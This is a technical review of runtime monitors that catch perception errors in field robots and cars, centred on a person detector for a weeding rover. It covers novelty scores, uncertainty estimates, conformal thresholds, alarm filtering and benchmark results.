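Whether an input is unusual, whether an output is wrong and whether an error is dangerous are separate questions, but research on monitors often conflates them. The Grillon weeding rover can help illustrate the difference. Biardeau and colleagues trained its obstacle network on 5,400 obstacle-free images from rapeseed fields, then tested it in both rapeseed and maize. Suppose a similar rover has a person detector trained only in rapeseed.

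| Situation | Unusual input? | Wrong output? | Dangerous error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rover enters an empty maize field and the detector reports nobody | Yes | No | No |
| In familiar rapeseed, the detector misses a worker 40 m away, behind a fence | No | Yes | No |
| In familiar rapeseed, the detector misses a worker in an ordinary pose 3 m ahead | No | Yes | Yes |
| In maize, the detector misses a worker 3 m ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |

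A monitor that responds to unusual inputs would stop the rover in the empty maize field but not for the worker 3 metres ahead in the rapeseed. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge monitors by whether they reject wrong outputs. In the paper's experiments, a monitor that was very good at recognising unusual inputs could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by how well they recognised such inputs did not identify the best one for catching errors.

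Whether an error is dangerous also depends on what the robot is doing. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) describe work on an automated car in which detection errors threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances. They suggest using this kind of analysis to build monitors specifically for the dangerous situations, and report that nobody had yet done so. The worker 3 metres ahead is in no danger from a rover that is standing still with its tool off, but a monitor that uses only the image can't take the rover's motion or tool state into account.

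### Checking the conditions and the image

The simplest monitor checks whether the robot is inside its operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It compares six measurements of the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and may roll by no more than 10 degrees. A field robot could apply the same kind of rule to the time of day, rainfall and crop height.

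Engineers can verify rules like these line by line, but a rule can only use what the robot measures. The runway system's design domain required clear daylight, and the monitor couldn't check this because the dataset contained no weather information. The domain is also a poor guide to what the network has learned. Only 64% of the training images in that dataset were inside the domain, so the researchers removed the others before training.

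A related check looks at the quality of the image. Dario and colleagues' version, which adapts an earlier aviation design, works as follows:

1. For every training image, calculate the brightness, the saturation (how strong the colours are), the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to the values of each property.
3. Choose limits that cut off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%.
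4. During operation, reject an image if any of its four values falls outside the limits.

The limits can together reject more images than they appear to. If the limits on each property exclude the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of ordinary images, they reject 2% of those images. Limits on four independent properties would together reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.

This check is well suited to detecting fog, glare and a badly defocused lens. It is nearly useless when a person is in an unfamiliar pose, because a kneeling worker in good light barely changes any of the four numbers. Mud that covers one corner of the lens might also go undetected, since each number describes the whole image. Engineers could reduce that problem by checking each part of the image separately, but that would cause more false alarms.

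### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Out-of-distribution scores are meant to capture more than brightness and blur. Partway through its calculation, a neural network turns the image into a long list of numbers called *features*. Similar images tend to produce similar lists, so if each list is treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, an unfamiliar image should be far from the training images.

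The nearest-neighbour method measures that distance directly. It stores the features of the training images, and for a new image x it calculates

s(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z(x) is the new image's features and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored point. A large s(x) means that the training set contains little like x. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, used the fifth-closest point when they applied the method to a person detector. They also tried ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, which first finds the main directions in which the training features vary. The score is the part of z(x) that those directions can't account for.

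Reconstruction error needs no access to the detector. Developers train a second network, an *autoencoder*, to squeeze an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The autoencoder practises only on normal images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. With x̂ as the rebuilt image, the score is

e(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images don't necessarily learn the same features, so the autoencoder may rebuild a scene well even when the detector fails on it. If the reconstruction error is summed over the whole image, a person who fills 1% of the pixels adds little to it, while a field of waving leaves may add a lot.

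All these scores measure how unusual an input is, so they have the problem shown in the table above. When Zimmermann and colleagues used them to predict missed people in everyday photographs, the scores were barely better than no monitor. The problem is worse on a farm, where a score based on images from April will probably rise as the crop grows, whether or not the detector still works among the taller plants. After a week of the resulting false alarms, someone will raise the threshold.

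### Estimating the detector's uncertainty

A monitor can raise an alarm when the detector gives a box a low confidence score. This can help with doubtful boxes, but a person the detector has missed completely may have no box and therefore no score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested low confidence as a warning sign of missed road users and found it worse than guessing. They think this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and a frame with more objects is likely to have a higher top score.

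An *ensemble* gets more information by running several networks on the same image. If M networks give a patch of the image probabilities p₁ to p_M of containing a person, their average and their disagreement are

p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_M) / M

u = [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²] / M

Suppose five networks return 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.10. The average is 0.57 and u is 0.12, which is a large disagreement for probabilities. A monitor could raise an alarm here even if the main network was one of the two that gave low probabilities. If all five return 0.05, u is zero and the monitor raises no alarm, although the worker may still be there. This could plausibly happen if all five networks were trained on the same images and those images contained few kneeling people.

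Repeated sampling, usually called Monte Carlo dropout, imitates an ensemble with one network. Developers often switch off random parts of a network during training to make it more robust. In repeated sampling, the robot also does this during operation, running the same image through the network many times and measuring how much the outputs vary. Both ensembles and repeated sampling multiply the computing load. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the available approximations are either too slow for real-time use or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems, though they expect this could change quickly.

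Calibration improves the scores without adding more networks. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the boxes scored 0.8 contain a person. Engineers adjust the scores until this holds on a held-out set of images. But calibration holds on average, over images like those in the held-out set, and it does not account for people the detector failed to box.

### Comparing frames and sensors

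An obstacle should not vanish for a tenth of a second and then return. A flicker monitor links boxes across frames and raises an alarm when an object disappears and then reappears. Similar rules can flag a label that keeps changing or a box whose size is implausible for its place in the image. In the Tempe crash, the label changed repeatedly, which a label check would have flagged.

Rules like these take little compute and are easy to understand. But they depend on the detector succeeding some of the time, so they can't flag a person it misses in every frame.

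A second sensor can reveal an object that the detector consistently misses. Ferreira and colleagues describe one monitor that compares detections from two cameras and another that compares a network's interpretation of the scene with the shapes in lidar data. If the lidar returns a solid cluster where the camera's detector reports open ground, one of them is wrong. In a standing crop, though, the plants would keep triggering such a monitor. Both sensors can also miss the same person, since dust may hide the person from both.

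### Training a model to predict errors

Another approach is to train a second model, the monitor, on the detector's mistakes. Developers run the detector on images with known answers, record whether it missed anyone in each image, and train the monitor to predict these misses. Because the monitor learns from wrong outputs directly, it can in principle recognise a familiar scene that the detector handles badly.

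Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor compares two descriptions of an image. One comes from the detector's internal features. The other comes from DINO, a large general-purpose image network. The monitor converts each into a vector of 64 numbers, a and b, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Training pulls the vectors together for images in which the detector found everyone and pushes them apart for images in which it missed someone. The monitor accepts an image only if s is above 0.843. Two random vectors with 64 components are almost always close to perpendicular, which gives an s near zero, so meaningless input should trigger an alarm by default. The drawbacks are that the robot has to run DINO alongside the detector, and that the alarm doesn't show where in the image the missed person might be.

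TRIM does something similar for a lidar detector, using several frames. It reads 640 channels from three places inside the detector and reduces each to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, 5th percentile and 95th percentile, giving 3,200 numbers per frame. A small network uses these numbers from the last few frames to estimate the chance that the detector is missing something now. Yatbaz and colleagues counted a miss only if the object was in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. This brings the label closer to danger, because a missed pedestrian behind the car doesn't count. Adding earlier frames improved the predictions slightly, and using only the first two places in the detector worked better than using all three.

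Monitors in this family are limited because they learn from mistakes somebody has already found. If the test images contain no people lying in maize, the monitor has no examples of the detector missing someone there. The detector and monitor may then fail on the same person for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure.

### The York process for building a monitor

Collecting thousands of real failures is slow, and on a farm it may be dangerous. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, a paper led from the University of York, set out a way to manufacture them by damaging good images. It has seven steps:

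1. Identify what could degrade the input, such as fog or grease on the lens, and write a formula that imitates it.
2. Apply the formulas to a clean dataset at several strengths and in every combination.
3. Measure the learned component's performance on each damaged dataset.
4. Label each dataset with a safety level, using performance thresholds from the system's safety analysis.
5. Mix the labelled images and divide them into training and test sets.
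6. Train a monitor to predict the safety level from an image.
7. Test the monitor.

The researchers tried it on a network that reads speed-limit signs. To imitate haze, they blended each pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here ε runs from 0 for no haze to 1 for nothing but haze. The formula multiplies every difference in brightness by 1 − ε. If a worker's jacket differs from the crop by 50 brightness units, haze of ε = 0.8 leaves a difference of 10. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

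The researchers applied 25 combinations of haze and blur, using five strengths of each, to 4,110 images, which produced 102,750 images. They assumed that the car could drive normally if the sign reader's accuracy was at least 70%, had to limit its speed if accuracy was between 40% and 70%, and had to stop driving itself if accuracy was below 40%. Fifteen combinations fell in the top band, seven in the middle and three at the bottom. The trained monitor usually chose the right band for a test image.

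However, each label applies to a whole dataset, so the monitor learns how damaged an image is, not whether the sign reader has misread it. On a farm, such a monitor could warn that dust has made the detector unreliable, but it would still label a sharp picture of a kneeling worker as normal operation, even if the detector missed the worker. The test was also easy. The images were only 32 pixels square, the haze was uniform, and versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and test sets. Vardal and colleagues present it as a demonstration and plan to study uneven damage, which would be closer to mud on a lens.

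The performance thresholds would also need rethinking. An accuracy of 70% may be tolerable when a car has many frames in which to detect a sign, but a safety analysis would be very unlikely to allow normal driving with a person detector that poor.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Nearly every monitor described so far produces a number, and engineers have to decide how high it may go before the robot reacts. They usually run the monitor on validation images, which were not used to train it, and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. Zimmermann and colleagues chose a rate of 5%. Alternatively, engineers can fix the share of failures that the monitor must catch and accept whatever false-alarm rate follows.

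If a robot processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, a false-alarm rate of 5% per image produces 1,800 false alarms an hour. To get down to one an hour, the rate would have to be about 0.003%. Estimating a rate that low takes hundreds of thousands of images, and neighbouring video frames are too alike to count as separate samples.

Waiting for stronger evidence reduces false alarms but takes time. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which concerns monitors for robots that follow learned policies, defines the detection time as the first moment when the score exceeds the threshold δ:

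T = the earliest t at which s(t) > δ

Raising the threshold δ can only delay the alarm time T or prevent the alarm. An obstacle monitor must raise the alarm early enough for the robot to stop, so a threshold that works at walking pace may be too high for a faster robot.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an engineer wants the detector to miss no more than 5% of people. She collects n people who were not in the training data and records the highest confidence the detector gives to each, with zero for anyone it doesn't find at all. She then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the detector's confidence threshold at position

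k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

where α is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding down. With 199 people and α = 0.05, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

The proof adds the next person the robot meets to the 199, making 200. If nothing distinguishes the new person from the others, their score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The detector misses them only if they land in one of the lowest 10 places, and the chance of that is at most 10/200, or 5%. This bound holds even if the network is inaccurate or its scores are uncalibrated. A bad detector gets a very low threshold and raises many false alarms. If it gives no score to ten of the 199 people, the threshold falls to zero and the robot has to stop for everything.

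The same calculation can limit a monitor's false alarms. The engineer collects scores from inputs the detector handled correctly, ranks them, and sets the alarm threshold near the top of the ranking.

The condition that nothing distinguishes the new person is called *exchangeability*. It means that shuffling the calibration examples together with the new one would not change the probability of the data. Random draws from a single unchanging population satisfy it. Calibrating in April and working in August violates it, as does counting 199 video frames of one worker as 199 people. Relying on exchangeability is a problem for a monitor, whose main purpose is to notice when conditions have changed.

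Even when the condition holds, the 5% is an average over everyone. All the misses could fall on people who are kneeling or lying down, as in the invented test set in the first section. An engineer can protect every group by calculating a separate threshold for each pose and using the lowest, but this requires at least 19 examples of each pose to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%. The guarantee also covers only one new person at a time, so it doesn't limit the chance of at least one miss over a whole season.

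### Monitoring continuously with a valid error rate

A monitor that checks its evidence many times a second has many chances to raise a false alarm. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a method that limits the chance of any false alarm during a run, however often the monitor checks. They note that earlier runtime methods based on conformal prediction don't provide this limit.

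One monitor checks a *barrier certificate*, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the robot. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average as the robot moves. If these conditions hold, a robot that starts in state x₀ has at most a B(x₀) chance of ever becoming unsafe. When a neural network learns B from data, the last condition may fail in the field, for instance because wet soil makes the robot slide further than it did in training.

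The monitor in effect bets against the certificate. After each step it calculates

Eₜ₊₁ = 1 + λₜ [B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ)]

and multiplies all the factors so far to get the total evidence M, which starts at 1. The stake λₜ is never negative and depends only on what has already happened. If the certificate is valid, B doesn't rise on average, so the bets don't make money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of M ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For a 5% false-alarm limit, the alarm sounds when M reaches 20.

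Engineers can also vary the threshold over a run of K steps by setting it to a^(K−t)/α at step t. If a is above 1, an early alarm needs stronger evidence, which helps if the robot wobbles when it sets off. Setting a below 1 makes early alarms easier to trigger, but the chance of a false alarm can then exceed α.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. The method caps λₜ at 1/B(xₜ) to keep M from going negative, so when B climbs steadily, M can't grow by a larger factor than B does. If a robot's B climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1, the lowest value an unsafe state can have, M grows by a factor of at most 10, but an alarm needs a factor of 20. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor tests whether the certificate is wrong and does not predict collisions.

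A further problem for obstacle detection is that B depends on the robot's state, including the distance to obstacles. If that distance comes from a detector that has missed the worker, B never rises and the monitor gets no evidence of the failure. The method seems better suited to detecting mud, slopes or worn brakes than missed people.

### Correcting the output instead of rejecting it

Most monitors can only accept or reject a detector's output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a method that replaces the output with a more cautious one. Before deployment, a network is trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perceived values from a driving simulator to estimate which true states could have produced a given perceived value. While driving, the software picks the riskiest of these states that a safe controller could still handle,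 then steers and brakes as if that state were the true one. If the camera puts the car ahead at 12 metres but the estimated set runs from 8 to 15, the controller uses 8 metres.

Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the truth and certain other assumptions hold. In their tests the set usually did contain the truth, and the exceptions explain the unsafe runs that the method failed to make safe. In the runs it did make safe, the car took only slightly longer than one with perfect perception.

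The idea works better for errors in distance than for obstacles the detector misses completely. A field robot's detector could report no obstacles while a worker is hidden in the crop 2 metres ahead. The robot never moves if this state is included in the set of states that could produce an empty report, but leaving it out means the guarantee doesn't cover the hidden worker. The robot would need other evidence to rule out a hidden worker, such as a crop too short to conceal anyone.

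### From a score to an alarm

A single high score should rarely stop a robot. Vardal and colleagues suggest that a monitor could wait for several high-risk inputs before giving a warning. Suppose the monitor requires at least three of the last five frames to exceed the threshold. If each normal frame has a 5% chance of exceeding it and the frames are independent, the chance of a false warning from any five frames is about 0.12%. A real failure that pushes the score above the threshold in 60% of frames would trigger a warning 68% of the time.

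At ten frames a second, waiting for the third high score takes at least 0.2 seconds, during which a rover moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 24 centimetres. The delay is usually worthwhile, but a dust cloud that lasts two seconds will satisfy the three-frame rule as easily as a real failure.

An alarm should be harder to clear than to raise. Otherwise, a score that hovers around the threshold makes the robot stop and start repeatedly. Engineers often use two thresholds. For example, the alarm might start when the score passes 0.8 and end only after the score has stayed below 0.5 for two seconds. If the alarm concerns a person who may still be nearby, even a long period of low scores isn't enough to clear it, as with the robotic mower in the first section.

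Memory can also prevent false alarms. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (Schreiber, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that predicts navigation failures in field robots, whose sensors are often blocked by leaves. The monitor combines current readings and planned movements with a summary of the robot's earlier state, and it adjusts how it uses that summary according to a learned estimate of how blocked the sensors are. This reduced false alarms, particularly when something briefly covered every sensor. The approach is reasonable for a leaf brushing past the lens, but for protecting people the memory should expire quickly, since someone can step into the crop row while the sensors are blocked.

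The alarm then has to reach something that can act on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what engineers should specify for every condition they monitor. The example values here are invented.

| What to specify | Example for a weeding rover's camera |
|---|---|
| The assumption | The lens is clean enough to show the ground ahead |
| The signal and how often it updates | Amount of edges in the lower half of the image, ten times a second |
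| The decision rule | Below the limit in three of the last five frames |
| The response and its deadline | Request a slowdown within 0.3 seconds |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | The farmer, after cleaning the lens |

With several monitors, the simplest rule is to react if any of them raises an alarm, but the false alarms then add up. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose counting only the alarms that matter in the current situation. For example, when an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline reports no obstacle, an inaccurate distance estimate is harmless, but a possible missed obstacle matters a great deal. When the vehicle does report an obstacle, they treat missed detections as irrelevant. (The paper's printed formula swaps the conditions for missed detections and false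 alarms, but the explanation beside it is clear.) Ignoring missed detections in this case would be unsafe on a farm, where a robot may detect a fence post and miss the person next to it.

Ruchkin and colleagues also want each monitor to report a confidence level instead of a yes or no. If two monitors each report 90% confidence that their assumption holds, multiplying gives 81% confidence that both hold, but this is correct only if the assumptions are independent. Otherwise, the confidence could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, and the range widens with more monitors.

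Monitors can fail too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* mentions stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and so many alerts that people stop responding. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so it looks the same as a working monitor that has detected no problem. The usual remedy is for the monitor to send a regular signal that it is working, and for the robot to treat a missing signal as an alarm.

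## How many dangerous mistakes do monitors catch?

The share of mistakes that a monitor catches means little without its false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm on every frame catches every mistake but is useless. Some studies report neither figure. Most of the evidence comes from road scenes and everyday photographs, but one test used the Grillon weeding rover in real crops.

### An anomaly detector in rapeseed and maize

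In June 2026, Biardeau and colleagues published results for VMTAD, the camera-based neural network they propose to cover the gap beneath the Grillon's lidar. VMTAD is an *anomaly detector*, which learns what a normal field looks like and flags whatever doesn't fit. This suits a rover because nobody can list everything that might be lying in a crop. VMTAD reconstructs a description of the current image with help from the two previous frames, and the image's score is the largest mismatch between the description and its reconstruction anywhere in the image.

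After training the network on obstacle-free rapeseed images, the researchers tested it on 3,000 other rapeseed images and 7,800 maize images. They report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of obstacle images flagged against the share of clear images flagged at each alarm threshold. The area equals the probability that a random obstacle image scores higher than a random clear one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

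| Method | AUROC in rapeseed | AUROC in maize | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMTAD, large version | 0.973 | 0.880 | 64 ms |
| VMTAD, small version | 0.950 | 0.823 | 14 ms |
| PatchCore | 0.977 | 0.917 | 36 ms |
| GeneralAD | 0.960 | 0.884 | 101 ms |
| SimpleNet | 0.938 | 0.919 | 17 ms |
| VQ-VAE, the best of three autoencoders | 0.775 | 0.640 | 5 ms |

PatchCore, SimpleNet and GeneralAD come from factory inspection, and the autoencoders come from earlier farm research. PatchCore, which compares image patches with a stored bank of normal ones, beat the large VMTAD in both crops and ran faster. VMTAD marked the obstacle's pixels more accurately (0.997 against 0.987 in rapeseed). This precision helps a robot steer around an obstacle but matters less for an emergency stop. On these figures, SimpleNet or PatchCore looks like the better choice for a rover that moves between crops.

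The researchers attribute VMTAD's drop in maize to its narrow representation of normal scenes, since it has to reconstruct them in detail. They think SimpleNet and GeneralAD learn a broader one, although GeneralAD's score fell nearly as far. Small shadows in the maize also produced isolated high scores. An image's score is its single worst mismatch, so one such shadow can trigger an alarm in an otherwise clear frame. This may be why VMTAD still scored 0.971 in maize when the researchers assessed it pixel by pixel.

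One rover took all the images around one French village. It recorded them in sequences of 600 frames, so the 3,000 rapeseed images come from only five sequences. People occasionally appear in the images, but the paper gives no separate result for them. It also doesn't test whether adding maize images to the training set would restore the score.

### Why a good AUROC does not give a usable alarm

The Grillon paper reports neither an alarm threshold nor a miss rate. Readers can't work out either one from the AUROC, because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would stop the rover constantly.

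At 10 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame gives 36 false-alarm frames an hour. If the scores of clear and obstacle images follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines a monitor's catch rate at that or any other false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate per clear frame | Alarm frames per hour | Obstacle frames flagged, AUROC 0.973 | Obstacle frames flagged, AUROC 0.880 |
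|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 86% | 51% |
| 1% | 360 | 65% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 36% | 8% |

The Grillon's real scores may not follow bell curves, so its catch rates could be better or worse than these. But a monitor can have an AUROC of 0.973 and still flag only about a third of obstacle frames, even at a false-alarm rate high enough to annoy a farmer.

A change of crop can also make a threshold unsuitable without changing the AUROC. If every image scored 0.2 higher in maize than in rapeseed, the ranking within maize would be the same, and so would the AUROC, but a threshold chosen in rapeseed might stop the rover in an empty maize field.

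Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how to choose thresholds for 24 monitors of image classifiers, using nine kinds of threat, such as blur and unknown objects. Thresholds worked best when the researchers chose them using examples of the threat that the monitor would later face. Adding a mixture of other threats instead did not work as well. When they chose thresholds by F1 without balancing the data, the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. They conclude that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists, but doesn't ensure that it is easy to find. A developer of farm robots has a harder task, because nobody has photographed the threats that matter most.

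*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots that follow learned policies. One monitor ranked failures well, but a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data would have produced a 26.5% rate in the test. Another had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, yet acting on its alarms was estimated to lose more than it saved. A third tended to raise the alarm too late for stopping to save much time.

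False-alarm rates also depend on what researchers count. *Progress Probes P²* counts a successful run as a false alarm if the monitor goes off at any point during it. By that measure, a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per frame would have a 99.8% chance of a false alarm in a ten-minute run, if its errors were independent.

### What filtering gains and what it costs

Thirty-six alarm frames an hour is one every 100 seconds, or 288 in an eight-hour day. One remedy is to stop the robot only when several frames in a row raise an alarm. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, requiring two in a row would reduce them from 36 an hour to about one every 28 hours.

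False alarms in successive frames usually aren't independent, because a shadow that triggers one alarm is still there a tenth of a second later. The table below therefore also covers a case where each false alarm has an even chance of continuing into the next frame. The last two columns show how far a rover moving at 1.2 metres per second travels, on average, before the alarm sounds for a real obstacle. As in the previous table, one monitor flags 90% of obstacle frames and the other 36%. Both flag each obstacle frame independently of the frames before it.

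| Alarm frames required in a row | False stops per hour, independent | False stops per hour, lingering | Distance before alarm, 90% flagged | Distance before alarm, 36% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 0.13 m | 0.33 m |
| 2 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.28 m | 1.3 m |
| 3 | under 0.001 | 4.5 | 0.45 m | 3.8 m |
| 5 | under 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.83 m | 31 m |

Filtering works well for a monitor that flags nearly every obstacle frame, because waiting for three flagged frames in a row adds about 30 cm of travel. For the weaker monitor, the same rule adds 3.5 metres, which is probably more than the distance at which the camera can first detect a person in the crop. Real delays would also vary more than these averages suggest, because misses tend to occur in consecutive frames.

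The delay adds to the time the rover already needs to stop. Biardeau and colleagues calculated that the Grillon, at its full speed of 1.2 metres per second, needs 63 cm to stop with the large VMTAD and 57 cm with the small one. The rover covers up to 41 cm of that distance before the brake command reaches its wheels. Camera capture and data transfer together take 170 milliseconds whichever network the rover uses, which limits how much a faster network can shorten the stopping distance.

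### Monitors trained on the detector's misses

Two 2026 benchmarks test monitors that are meant to predict when another detector has missed something, unlike anomaly detectors, which look for obstacles themselves. The results differ widely.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested their monitor on 2,693 everyday photographs containing people. Without a monitor, the camera detector found 64.3% of the people. With the alarm set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. For comparison, they also tried out-of-distribution (novelty) scores, which raised the figure only to about 65%.

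The monitor helped less in conditions closer to a farm's. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, it raised recall from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including bad weather, cartoons and tattoos, average recall rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but its results table contradicts this. All these figures exclude the rejected photographs, and a robot would have to slow down or stop for each one.

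Yatbaz and colleagues tested their lidar monitor, TRIM, on 6,019 frames of city driving. The detector missed at least one road user in 918 of them. TRIM's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.929 for Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor.

| Share of frames with a miss that TRIM flags | Share of good frames it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95% setting, the monitor would flag about 870 frames with a miss and 3,870 without one. A flagged frame would then have an 18% chance of containing a miss, barely above the 15% for a random frame. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only about 4% of unflagged frames would contain a miss, but just a fifth of all frames would be unflagged. A robot could perhaps go faster when there is no alarm, but stopping at every alarm would leave it stationary most of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend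 the monitor only as a supplement to other evidence.

Using four frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate at the 95% setting from 82% to 76%. The gain is small, and the test covered only one detector and one dataset.

The two AUROCs aren't directly comparable because the sensors, scenes and definitions of a miss differ. Both monitors may have relied partly on crowded scenes containing more misses. That pattern holds for city streets and group photographs, but it would help little in a field with one worker.

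Benchmarks can also leave out the most dangerous mistake, which is missing an object altogether. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) finds that the benchmark researchers normally use to test object detectors on unknown objects does not penalise this mistake. A detector would lose marks for labelling a calf as a dog, but not for failing to report the calf. Dario and colleagues use measures better suited to safety. They score a monitor by the danger it removes, the danger that remains and how much it reduces useful operation.

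### The dispute over novelty

The poor results for novelty scores support Guérin and colleagues' argument that detecting unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs is the wrong goal for a monitor. They argue first that nobody can say exactly which inputs count as unfamiliar. When they doubled the brightness of a set of test photographs, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A perfect novelty detector would reject four correct answers for every wrong one if the brightened photographs count as unfamiliar, and would let all the new errors through if they count as familiar.

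Their second argument is that networks also make mistakes on familiar images. To measure how much this matters, they paired each of three standard image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar input, some showing unknown objects, some with changes such as blur, and some altered to fool the network. With two networks, this made 54 test scenarios. They then simulated a perfect novelty detector by telling it which images were unfamiliar. Even in the scenarios with unknown objects, where every unfamiliar image produces an error, it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on the other two kinds.

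They also compared six real monitors across the same scenarios. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it did not stand out in the same way when they scored the monitors on recognising unfamiliar images. These experiments tested classifiers on small images, not obstacle detectors, but Zimmermann and colleagues' results with people support the same conclusion.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common novelty scores can't even detect novelty reliably, because a network learns only the features that help with its own task. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A farm detector trained to separate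 people from plants could likewise lack features that distinguish a calf from a bush.

The case for keeping novelty monitors is that they cover situations for which nobody has collected examples of errors. Joris Guérin himself co-wrote Dario and colleagues' 2026 paper, which treats novelty checks as one of three complementary kinds of monitor. The second kind checks the design domain, and the third looks for signs of error inside the network or in its output. The domain and novelty checks can reject an image before the detector runs.

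Some of Zimmermann and colleagues' results support this position. On sketches, the best novelty score raised recall among accepted images from 24.9% to 34.1%, while their own monitor, trained on the detector's errors, raised it only to 29.5%. Novelty seems to be a useful warning when the change is drastic, but on bad-weather photographs, which are much closer to the conditions a tractor works in, the novelty scores added only one or two percentage points.

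A novelty monitor's value is also hard to quantify. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that developers can measure its false-alarm rate on normal data, but can't measure its overall catch rate without a representative sample of everything unexpected. The value of simple design-domain checks is easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of all out-of-scope uses of a vehicle function happen outside Germany, and a location check catches 99% of those, so it catches at least 49.5% of the total. A crop-height limit on a weeding rover would allow the same kind of calculation.

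Guérin and colleagues' criticism only partly applies to the Grillon's anomaly detector, because the detector is meant to find unfamiliar objects in the row. But it can't distinguish these objects from harmless crops or shadows that are also unfamiliar, which worsened its results in maize.

### When a better detector weakens its monitor

Even a carefully measured catch rate may not last, because it depends on which mistakes the detector makes. For example, a detector might miss 100 people in a season, 80 standing and 20 lying down, while a lidar monitor catches all of the standing people and none of those lying down. The monitor's catch rate is then 80%. If retraining cuts the standing misses to 20 and doesn't change the lying-down misses, the catch rate falls to 50%, but the detector and monitor together still miss 20 people. If retraining also raises the lying-down misses to 25, the detector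 misses only 45 people instead of 100, but the robot is more dangerous because 25 people are now missed by both the detector and the monitor.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (University of Florence and City, University of London, 2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a hand-written lidar monitor could brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios with varying traffic. Whenever the car crashed, they replayed the run and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds, to count how many crashes it prevented. The table gives the results in the lightest traffic.

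| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

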